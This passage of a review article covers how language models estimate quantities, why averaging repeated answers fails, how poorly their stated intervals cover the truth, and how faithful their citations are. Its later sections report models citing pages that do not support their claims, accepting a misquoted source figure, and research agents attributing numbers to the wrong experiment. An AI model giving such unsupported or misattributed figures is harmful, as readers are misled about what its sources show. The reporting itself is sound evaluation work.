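Chuang and colleagues also tested forecasts, such as how many vehicles Ford would sell in a quarter of 2024. The median did well here too, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.10 for most models. But nearly every question included the figure for an earlier period, and repeating that figure gives an average error of 0.085, so these results are little evidence of how well the models can estimate.

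### Fifteen open-weight models

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied repeated answers on a much larger scale in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 realFP problems from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 11 had fewer than 15 billion.

Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of single answers were correct "to the order of magnitude", which the study defines strictly as an error of at most 0.5 in log10, or a factor of about 3.2 either way. Between 22% and 52% were within a factor of ten, and between 30% and 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the most accurate by all three measures, ahead of models more than three times its size.

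On 500 Science Olympiad questions from the set used by Epstein and colleagues, the models did somewhat better. Between 15% and 46% of answers met the strict standard, and between 17% and 54% were off by more than a factor of 100. The two sets are not exactly comparable, because the Olympiad answer key gives only powers of ten.

Some of the errors may be in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for problems where the models' answers were close to each other but far from the key, and found 29 out of 529. Four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 hardly changed the results, so a faulty answer key cannot explain most of the error.

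All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The crossover was typically at about 10^6.3, or 2 million. Above it, a typical model's estimate fell short by roughly another factor of 2.3 (0.37 in log10) for each tenfold increase in the true answer.

On that trend, a model asked about the 2.9 billion cups of coffee would answer about 200 million, and one asked about a quantity whose true value is 100 would answer about 4,000. Individual answers vary widely around the trend. On the Olympiad questions, the two most accurate models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-27B, showed almost none of this pull toward the middle.

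A user can't correct for this by stretching the estimates away from 2 million, because an estimate of 200 million could be an underestimate of 2.9 billion or a large overestimate of 5 million. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted the best linear correction to problems with known answers, it moved the estimates closer together. The pull toward the middle comes partly from ignorance, since someone who knows little about a quantity has good reason to guess something of ordinary size.

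### Why averaging fails

Fortuna and Bertalanič combined the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model by taking the geometric mean, which is the ordinary average on a log scale. Using 30 copies instead of one reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, and by at most 5.4% for any model. If the answers to each question had been scattered independently around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

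Suppose the true value is 1 million and three draws from a model give 0.2, 1 and 5 million. Their average absolute error in log10 is 0.47, but their geometric mean is exactly 1 million, so combining them removes the error completely. Now suppose a second model gives 20, 30 and 45 million. The average error is 1.48, and the geometric mean, 30 million, has the same error, so combining the draws doesn't help. The second model makes roughly the same error in every draw, and averaging removes only the differences between draws.

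In general, the error of one answer is the sum of two parts: the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the deviation of the particular answer from that average. Let A be the variance of the shared part across questions, and B the variance of the deviations. For a team of N independent draws, the variance of the error is

A + B/N

A larger team reduces the second term but leaves A as it is. In the typical model, A made up 0.906 of the total. With 30 draws, the variance falls only from 1 to 0.906 + 0.094/30 = 0.909. The same calculation gives the number of fully independent draws that a team of thirty is worth:

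30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10

Even an infinitely large team would be worth no more than that. The average size of the error shrinks even less than the variance does, because in most teams, as in the second example, all the draws fall on the same side of the truth.

The same reasoning explains why the median worked so well for Mixtral on the marble questions. Its answers were scattered across the scale, so B was large. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the marble questions to 14 of their models and also found the largest benefit where the draws varied most. For gpt-oss-20b, only about a fifth of the variance on these questions was shared, and combining thirty draws reduced its error by 21.7%. The median improvement across the 14 models was 2.1%.

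On realFP, raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.4 to 1.0 spread the answers out but changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. Letting the copies read each other's answers and revise their own shrank the spread by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

People can share errors too. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people to estimate the yearly number of US car accidents, for which their reference answer was 24.1 million. The middle half of the direct guesses lay between 100,000 and 1.5 million, so averaging those guesses would not have come close.

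Using different models helps a little more. For five models of similar accuracy, a mixed team had 6.6% less error than single-model teams had on average. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. The models' errors were strongly correlated, even after the researchers removed the shared tendency to guess toward the middle. This might be because the models learned from similar text, or because some questions mislead all of them in the same way.

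### Prompts that impose a strategy

If every draw makes the same mistake, a different method of estimating might avoid it. Fortuna and Bertalanič wrote five prompts that each impose a strategy:

- multiply a short chain of factors
- start from a similar quantity of known size and adjust it
- find a lower and an upper bound and take the geometric middle
- work backwards from the units of the answer
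- use only quantities that the model can defend or put bounds on, and check the result by a second route

When the five different models in a team each received a different strategy, the team's error was 0.10 lower in log10, or 4.6%, than when all five used the first strategy. The difference could be due to chance, because the researchers tested six prompt changes and the result is not significant after correcting for that. The experiment also doesn't show which strategy is best.

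It is also a weak test of the strategies because the prompts told the models to write the final number before the reasoning. Language models produce text in order, so the reasoning cannot have improved a number that was already written. Six models still had a lower error, by 0.20 in log10, with a prompt that described decomposition than with one that only asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both prompts asked for the number first, so the instruction must have affected the guess itself.

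Another prompt tested decomposition more directly by having the models list their factors and a calculator multiply them. This increased the team's error by 0.54, a factor of about 3.5. The share of single answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population and the radius of the Earth, made the results even worse.

T5 had shown the same pattern in 2021, when its programs scored below its direct answers unless it was given the facts. Fortuna and Bertalanič explain that perfect arithmetic doesn't help when the model has chosen the wrong factors, and that the product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong intuitive guess. A general list of constants doesn't help either, because it rarely contains the particular values a problem needs. These models, like the people who had to estimate Argentine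 immigration, would have been more accurate if they had guessed the answer directly.

### Stronger models

Results for small models with thinking disabled do not show what the strongest models can do. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no frontier, closed or reasoning models. They turned off thinking modes, limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and in most conditions required the number before the reasoning. They list longer reasoning and looking up a value for each factor as untested. The GPT and Llama results from 2023 and 2025 also come from models now several generations old.

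In the older experiments, GPT-3.5 more than doubled its score when given the facts. This suggests that a model that remembers more facts, or finds them by searching the web, should gain more from decomposition than these small models did. A stronger model should also choose better factors. The conditions from the human experiments would still apply, and decomposition would not help if the model knew the parts no better than the whole.

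Averaging may also work better for stronger models, at least on other tasks. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. The models gave probabilities rather than estimates of quantities. A formula that learned from past questions how much weight to give each model was more accurate than any single model and than simple averages, so the models' errors must have differed enough for the weighting to help.

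The same study gives a reason to be careful with high scores on old test questions. The larger commercial models seemed 35.8% better than the small ones, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on questions whose outcomes became known only after all the models' training data ended. The realFP problems and their answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have seen them in training, and a fair test of its ability to estimate would need new questions.

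## Whether models' intervals contain the truth

A single interval like specimen D's can't show whether a model's stated confidence levels are accurate. Since 2025, researchers have measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, over hundreds of school-competition questions, population statistics and forecasts. In nearly every test, coverage fell short of the stated level, sometimes by about 10 percentage points and sometimes by more than 80.

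### Olympiad questions

Epstein and colleagues built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). They kept 500 of the questions for the final evaluation and asked models for intervals at the 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% confidence levels. Each bound had to be a whole power of ten, and a model could give the same power for both if its confidence was high enough.

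Averaged over the models, the 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time. The confidence level requested made almost no difference. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the 90% intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time, the 95% intervals 59% and the 99% intervals 64%.

The misses were also large. At the 99% level, the interval score multiplies the distance of each miss by 200, and GPT-4o-mini's average score was 238. This implies that when an interval missed, the true answer was on average about three powers of ten beyond the nearest bound. A few extreme questions may account for much of that average distance, since answers on the test can range from 10^-100 to 10^100.

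FermiEval tested small models: GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of xAI's Grok, and some open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt limited each answer to 256 tokens, which left little room for a derivation. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well a strong model would do with space to reason.

Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same flat coverage at lower levels. Overprecision is the psychologists' term for too much certainty about the accuracy of one's own knowledge, and they usually measure it by asking people for intervals. Bahaj and colleagues put nearly 7,000 numerical questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini at levels from 60% to 95%. These are GPT-4o-mini's results with the simplest prompt:

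| Questions | Coverage at 60% | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General academic subjects | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Medicine | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Company financial reports | 17% | 18% | 21% |

On the medical questions, the model's intervals contained the truth about 60% of the time at both the 60% and 95% confidence levels, so it was almost perfectly calibrated at 60% and badly overconfident at 95%. On the general questions, it was underconfident at 60%. A test at a single level could therefore have made the model look well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident, depending on the level and the questions. Coverage was low on the financial questions, which is not surprising because they refer to particular reports that the prompts apparently left out.

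Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the confidence level requested and the width of the interval. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because they measured widths in ordinary units and some answers run into the trillions, so a few enormous intervals can dominate the correlation.

### The truncated-belief hypothesis

Why would coverage level off at around 65%? Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models have a "perception tunnel". Suppose a model's knowledge supports a full probability distribution for the answer, but each time it responds, it works with only a slice of that distribution. The slice contains a share β of the probability and starts at a random place. The model then calculates its bounds correctly, but from the slice alone. If the full distribution is well calibrated, an interval with a stated level of 1 − α will have

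coverage = β × (1 − α)

With β = 0.65, predicted coverage is 58.5% at the 90% level, 61.8% at 95%, 64.4% at 99% and 64.9% at 99.8%, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's observed coverage. Predicted coverage cannot exceed β at any level.

The hypothesis fits the results poorly at lower confidence levels. With β = 0.7, coverage should rise from 42% at the 60% level to 67% at the 95% level. On the general questions from Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 69% at the 60% level and 67% at the 95% level. Both studies fit a simpler explanation, that these small models give much the same interval whatever confidence level they are asked for.

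The hypothesis suggests a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times. If the slice moves between answers, the repeated answers will reveal more of the distribution. For a 90% interval, an evaluator would take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these two values approach the correct bounds of the full distribution for any β.

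Bahaj and colleagues tried a cruder version, merging three of GPT-4o-mini's intervals into one that spanned all three. This raised coverage on the medical questions from 60% to 71%. Merging nine intervals from different levels raised it to 82%, while averaging the bounds of three intervals gave only 57%. Merging always widens an interval, though, and without an interval score it is unclear whether the extra coverage justified the extra width. When they instead showed the model its earlier intervals and asked it to propose a better one, coverage fell to 51%.

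Other evidence suggests that the written interval leaves out uncertainty that the model's output probabilities contain. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to each power of ten. Coverage rose to 85% at the 90% level, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%. The interval score improved at the 99% level, from 238 to 191, but got worse at the 90% level, from 27.9 to 33.3.

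### Statistics unlikely to have been published

To avoid testing what models had memorised, Renda and colleagues computed 178 new statistics from three datasets, many of them with up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The raw data are public, but probably no one has published that average.

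They asked for a full distribution and compared it with what someone could learn from a few random samples, such as the records of five patients. The table shows the results for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The last column gives the model's CRPS divided by the five-sample estimate's CRPS, so a value above 1 means the model did worse.

| Data | Model closer than 5 samples | Model closer than 30 samples | CRPS relative to 5 samples |
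|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and salaries | 37% | 9% | 2.42 |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 1.01 |
| US health survey | 74% | 38% | 1.17 |

Overall, Renda and colleagues judge a model's distribution to be about as useful as five samples. In the finance row, thirty samples do no better against the model than five, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even thirty give a poor estimate of the average. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five samples gave a better estimate than the samples alone about 70% of the time in all three domains.

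The best models were overconfident about companies and health but underconfident about salaries. If a distribution is a well-calibrated bell curve, 80% of true values fall within about 1.3 standard deviations of its centre. For these models, the distance that contained 80% ranged from 1 to 2.5 standard deviations across the three domains. Their guesses also tended to be too high in all three.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) used similar data and got much worse results. They asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, again choosing statistics that don't appear directly in published sources, and required a 95% interval with each answer. Depending on the model and its settings, only 9% to 44% of the intervals contained the true value. The figure was 42.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 9.5% for its smaller model Claude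 Haiku 4.5, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Opus 4.5's estimates were quite accurate. Its median error was about 23% of the true value, or 0.1 in log10, which would earn about 0.97 on the score for Fermi problems. But more than half of its intervals missed the true value because they were too narrow even for errors this small.

The wording of the questions may have contributed. One asks for the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, with "a 95% confidence interval". Published surveys often give confidence intervals too, but those cover only the error from questioning a sample of the population, and they are narrow in large surveys. A model might imitate such an interval instead of giving one that reflects how uncertain its own recall is. The experiment can't show which kind of interval the models gave.

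Some intervals were also so far from the true value that widening them by a few points would not have been enough to include it. On percentages from the US health survey, the models' median guess was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

### Forecasts of numbers in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko found the best coverage of the four main studies. Their benchmark, QuantSightBench, has 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the world's silver deficit in 2025. The outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval.

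None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2, an open-weight model, had the lowest coverage at 61.5%. Newer models generally had higher coverage than older ones from the same company.

Coverage fell as the quantities grew. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. The answer to the coffee question is in the billions, so it falls in this higher range.

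Every model tended to give wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, on questions where its estimates were further off. So the models could partly tell hard questions from easy ones, but they didn't widen their intervals enough on the hard ones.

The model with the highest coverage isn't always the most useful. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4's 74.6%, but a clearly better interval score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide intervals that still missed the true value on 32% of questions.

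### Models released since mid-2026

Two tests of newer models show that the problem remains. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulated a food delivery company in New York and gave AI agents its database of 235 tables and statistical software. It tested 14 models available in September 2026, of which Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest. Some tasks required forecasts with 80% intervals. Across 4,553 forecast series, these intervals contained the outcome 44.8% of the time.

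The agents had far more relevant data than a model that answers the coffee question from memory. But an interval based on data can be narrow and still miss the true value. In one task, an agent forecasts a monthly cost for May from records that end in April. The April figure was $1.44 million, and repeating it would miss the May figure by $1.41 million, because the cost depends on a minimum-pay rule that the agent has to work out from the records. An interval based on past fluctuations around the April figure would also miss. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that models often analysed the wrong quantity, and a margin calculated from the data does not allow for that mistake.

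*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave agents artificial datasets and asked, for example, how much an irrigation programme increases soil erosion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first overall on the main exam, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 46% of the time. Every model in the test was weakest at calibrating its intervals, and most misses came from intervals that were too narrow.

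Some new models do much better when they only have to say how likely a single answer is to be right. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers with a confidence of 90% or more in the easier condition. Its confidence in these answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% were correct. When the evidence was buried in other material, accuracy in this group fell to 88.9%, but average confidence fell only to 93.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more overconfident. In the easier condition, its confidence in such answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct.

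*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, found that newer models were not always better calibrated even on this easier task, though two models had better-calibrated confidence than its human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident on this test but overconfident in its forecasts for QuantSightBench.

### Why the coverage figures differ

The results for intervals cover a very wide range:

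| Questions | Information available | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad questions, small models | memory | 99% | about 65% |
| Population statistics | memory | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| News forecasts | searchable news articles | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Forecasts for a simulated company | company database | 80% | 44.8% |
| Causal effects, GPT-6 Astra only | dataset | 95% | 46% |

The type of question seems to matter most. Two of these studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its 95% intervals for population statistics contained the true value only 42.6% of the time. Its 90% intervals for news forecasts contained it more often, 65% to 73% of the time, even without searching.

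This makes sense if calibration is a property of a model paired with a set of questions, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. A model that always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, and overconfident on harder ones. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest.

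Some of the news questions were easy in this sense. One was how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 Air India crash. The searchable articles cover the period of the crash, so a model could find a figure close to the answer of 260. By contrast, no article would contain the share of Germans with an extreme personality score.

The tests also require different levels of precision. In FermiEval, each bound is a whole power of ten, so even an interval with the same power at both ends covers a factor of ten. An interval for a percentage in the survey questions might have to be right to within a few points. Small, old models could therefore reach 65% on FermiEval while Opus 4.5 reached 43% on the survey questions.

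For the same reason, the age of the models can't explain the differences between studies. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are newer and stronger than any model tested in FermiEval but had lower coverage on a different test. Within a single study, where all the models answer the same questions, larger and newer models usually did better.

### What happens when the question names no level

Qin and Andriushchenko also tested two models on prompts that ask for an interval without specifying how likely it should be to contain the outcome. Specimen B's range is an answer of this kind.

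| Model | Coverage, no level named | Coverage, 90% named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% |

Without a named confidence level, the models gave ranges that contained the outcome about two times in three. Naming the level raised this coverage by about 7 points in both cases, but coverage was still about 15 points below the target.

The interval score got much worse when the prompt didn't state a confidence level, rising from 7.3 to 11.4 for GPT-5.4 and from 7.0 to 10.7 for Opus 4.6. Part of this rise comes from the grading if the score used the multiplier for a 90% interval. The drop in coverage doesn't depend on the multiplier.

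Unlike GPT-4o-mini, larger models also adjust their intervals to the confidence level requested. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, all three gave wider intervals at higher levels. But they didn't widen them enough, and the share of intervals that contained the true value fell furthest below the requested level at 95%.

### Does more reasoning help?

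The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed. In the forecasting test, more effort helped the two Anthropic models, while GPT-5.1 did best at the medium setting. In this comparison, the models received background information but could not search.

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
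| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Hobor and colleagues found no such gain for population statistics. More effort made the intervals wider on average but didn't significantly change coverage. Results differed between models. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, and hardly any further at high effort. Other comparisons are unreliable because a model did not always answer the same questions at each setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions at the lowest setting because it used up its 2,000 tokens before reaching an answer. Renda and colleagues also found that neither o4-mini's effort setting nor the way of asking for the distribution had an important effect.

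Telling GPT-4o-mini, an older model without built-in reasoning, to work step by step made a larger difference. In the study by Bahaj and colleagues, the instruction raised its average coverage from 68% to 80% on general questions and from 60% to 67% on medical ones, but it didn't help GPT-3.5.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, reached a much more positive conclusion about confidence in single answers. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and made it reason for a fixed number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped early. They then measured how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

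The measure of confidence was 0.56 without reasoning, 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with much longer reasoning. It also rose on factual questions, such as where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born, even though reasoning hardly improved the answers. With 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on these questions went from 51% to 53%, while the measure of confidence went from 0.66 to 0.84.

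This is consistent with the results for intervals, because separating right answers from wrong ones is a different skill from calibration. After some reasoning, the model's average confidence was about 95% for right answers and about 80% for wrong ones, which was lower but still far too high. Similarly, a model can give wider intervals on harder questions and still make all of them too narrow.

The kind of reasoning may also matter. Podolak and Verma believe long reasoning helps because it brings up alternatives. For example, if the reasoning includes both Cambridge and London as possible birthplaces for Babbage, that is grounds for lower confidence. They found that a second model could reconstruct similar confidence figures from the reasoning alone.

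A derivation often follows a single path. Once a model has written that a cup takes 10 grams of coffee, the rest of the calculation treats that figure as known. Epstein and colleagues argue more generally that committing to one line of reasoning reduces a model's uncertainty about the answer, whether or not the reasoning is right. If so, more tokens would help only if the model uses them to try other values, such as 7 or 14 grams, or to break the problem down differently.

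### Does searching help?

In QuantSightBench, search improved coverage and interval scores most for weaker, open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. It helped the strongest models less, because they already did fairly well with a short background text. Coverage was about 86% when a model needed one round of searching and 65% when it needed five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra rounds are a sign of a difficult question rather than the cause of the lower coverage.

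In a small experiment, Hobor and colleagues compared four models with and without web search on up to 100 questions each. The version with search was closer to the truth in only 39.8% of cases. With search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the difference could be due to chance.

This is probably because Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that no source gives directly, so a search would mostly find figures for a different group, year or definition. A model that uses one of these figures may do worse than it would from memory. Coffee is a better subject for a search, since official statistics give total consumption. The experiment measured the error of the estimates, so it doesn't show how search affects coverage.

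### Conformal correction

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, an evaluator can measure the shortfall on questions with known answers and widen later intervals to match. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this with a guarantee. Suppose an evaluator wants 90% intervals for questions about how much of something the world consumes in a day, and has nine such questions with reliable reference answers.

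1. The evaluator asks the model for a 90% interval on each of the nine questions.
2. For each question, the evaluator measures how far the true value lies outside the interval in log10. If the interval is 10 to 20 million and the true value is 40 million, the distance is log10(40/20) = 0.30. If the true value is 15 million, it is inside, and the distance to the nearest bound counts as negative, −0.12.
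3. The evaluator sorts the nine results. Suppose they are −0.20, −0.15, −0.12, −0.08, −0.05, −0.02, 0.06, 0.15 and 0.30. Six of the intervals contain the truth, so coverage is 67%.
4. The evaluator multiplies 0.9 by the number of questions plus one and rounds up. Here 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the correction is the ninth result, 0.30.
5. For every new question, the evaluator moves both bounds outward by 0.30, which is a factor of 2. An interval of 2 to 4 billion cups becomes 1 to 8 billion.

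The method works because the result for a tenth question of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. Otherwise, the true value is at most 0.30 outside the original interval, and the widened interval contains it. For an 80% level, the correction would be the eighth result, 0.15, and the coffee interval would become 1.4 to 5.7 billion.

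Epstein and colleagues applied this version to FermiEval, using their other 500 questions to find the correction. Coverage came close to the stated level for all the models. Although the intervals were wider, the average interval score improved by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level.

Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each interval in proportion to its original width. They divided the error of each estimate by the width of its interval and took a high value, q, from the sorted results as before. The new interval extends q original widths to either side of the estimate. This preserves the difference between questions the model found hard and those it found easy, whereas the first version widens all intervals by the same factor. The method would not work for an interval whose bounds are equal, which FermiEval allows, because its width would stay at zero.

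Coverage rose to nearly 95% for most combinations of model and subject, but the intervals became much wider. The values of q were typically between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as widening the intervals 2 to 5 times. Because the new interval extends q times the original width in each direction, it is in fact 4 to 10 times as wide as the original.

Both versions need at least 9 labelled questions for a 90% interval, 19 for a 95% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. With fewer, the formula selects a position past the end of the list of results, and the method can't give finite bounds. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions for each model and subject, which is too few for the guarantee at the 95% level they use. They had at most 30, and with 30 the correction is the largest result in the list, so a single bad estimate can set the width of every later interval.

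The guarantee is also an average over all sets of labelled questions the evaluator might have drawn. With only nine labelled questions, the corrected "90%" intervals have a 13% chance of containing fewer than 80% of future answers. With 500, coverage will usually be within 3 points of 90%.

The labelled questions must also resemble the new ones. A correction calculated from Olympiad questions isn't guaranteed to give the intended coverage on population statistics, and one calculated from easy consumption questions may be too small for hard ones. Even when the questions are similar, intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time overall could do so 98% of the time for small quantities and 82% for large ones. The evaluator can check for such differences and calculate a separate correction for each group, but each group then needs its own labelled questions.

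## Whether the steps and sources shown support the number

A derivation helps a reader only if it gives the stated number and its inputs are true, and an accurate estimate guarantees neither. One problem in the realFP set asks how many people are airborne over Europe at any moment, and the reference answer is 85,090. Google's T5 wrote a program that returned 100,000, which scores 0.98 out of 1. But Kalyan and colleagues show that the program multiplied 10,000 people in the air by 10 "stations in Europe".

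The reference solution multiplies 1.27 million people in the air worldwide by 6.7%, which it uses as Europe's share of the Earth. T5's number of people was therefore 127 times too low and its multiplier about 149 times too high, and the two errors happened to cancel. The reference solution isn't very solid either, because Europe covers about 6.7% of the Earth's land but only about 2% of its surface, and planes also fly over oceans.

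A reader can check three things about a derivation:

- whether the arithmetic, including the units, gives the stated answer
- whether the inputs match their sources
- whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer

A derivation can pass one of these checks and fail another. T5's estimate of 100,000 came from the steps shown, because a computer executed them, and the arithmetic is correct, since 10,000 times 10 is 100,000. But the inputs are wrong, and multiplying people by stations doesn't give a number of people.

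### Redoing the arithmetic

Readers can check the arithmetic with a calculator, which is useful because a model's number and its working don't always agree. For example, T5's programs typically gave a different result from its direct answers to the same problems. Working that leads to a different number from the one the model stated doesn't support the stated number.

The evaluator also has to decide how much rounding to allow, and needs a stricter tolerance for quoted inputs than for the final estimate. *How Are Citations Wrong?*, a 2026 test of whether models can spot misrepresented sources, includes a case where the correct difference between two figures was 278 and the citing text gave 300. One model worked out the 278 and still accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". The eight models tested split three to five on this case. An 8% difference hardly matters in the final answer to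 a Fermi problem, but it is an error in a figure that a model claims to have taken from a source.

### Checking inputs against their sources

Assistants with web access usually provide links. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots cited at least one page in 85% to 98% of their answers. The chatbots that cited most often were not clearly the most accurate, but six chatbots are too few to establish much about how citing relates to accuracy.

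Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked whether the cited pages support the facts, numbers and dates attached to them. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, fetched every cited page and had another model compare it with the claim. These are five of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
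| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links nearly always led to a relevant page, but the page often didn't contain the claim. The strict method probably lowers the figures in the last column. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, and they counted a claim as unsupported if the grader was uncertain.

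More searching made the citations worse. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make only 2 tool calls, but just 17% with 150 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when combining many pages.

Other audits give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another where the best system reached only 65%. The figures depend heavily on what counts as support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations that three open-weight models gave when answering biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. The share of supported claims is therefore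 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts. Partial support may be useless when the claim is an input to an estimate. For example, a page about coffee drinking in the United States is relevant to world consumption but doesn't give the number.

The most detailed audit of numbers covers papers written by AI research agents, where the sources are the agents' own result files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 such papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have passed 87% to 95% of these misattributed values.

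The same could easily happen with coffee. If a model gave 179.7 million bags as world consumption for 2025/26, a checker who only searched for that number in the US Department of Agriculture's circular would find it but miss the error, because the figure is the forecast for 2026/27. The checker also has to compare how the number is labelled, including the season.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks numerical claims against source files by comparing the words around each number with the labels in the files. It confirmed 85 claims, or 23% of those it checked, and people could trace 78 of the 85 to the right source. But people could also trace more than half of the claims the program had not confirmed, so an evaluator should look more closely at an unconfirmed number rather than treat it as false.

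Some citations contradict the answer because the model never opened the page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered from the short extracts in the search results 53.6% of the time. In a controlled test of seven model configurations, a citation contradicted 6.4% of the answers based only on extracts, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened the cited page.

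When models had to name a source, 27 of the 33 citations given with outdated answers contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 given with current answers. Specimen E's old consumption figure of 7.7 million tonnes could have arisen this way, if the model recalled the number from memory and linked to newer statistics. A reader who opened the link would then find the right figure.

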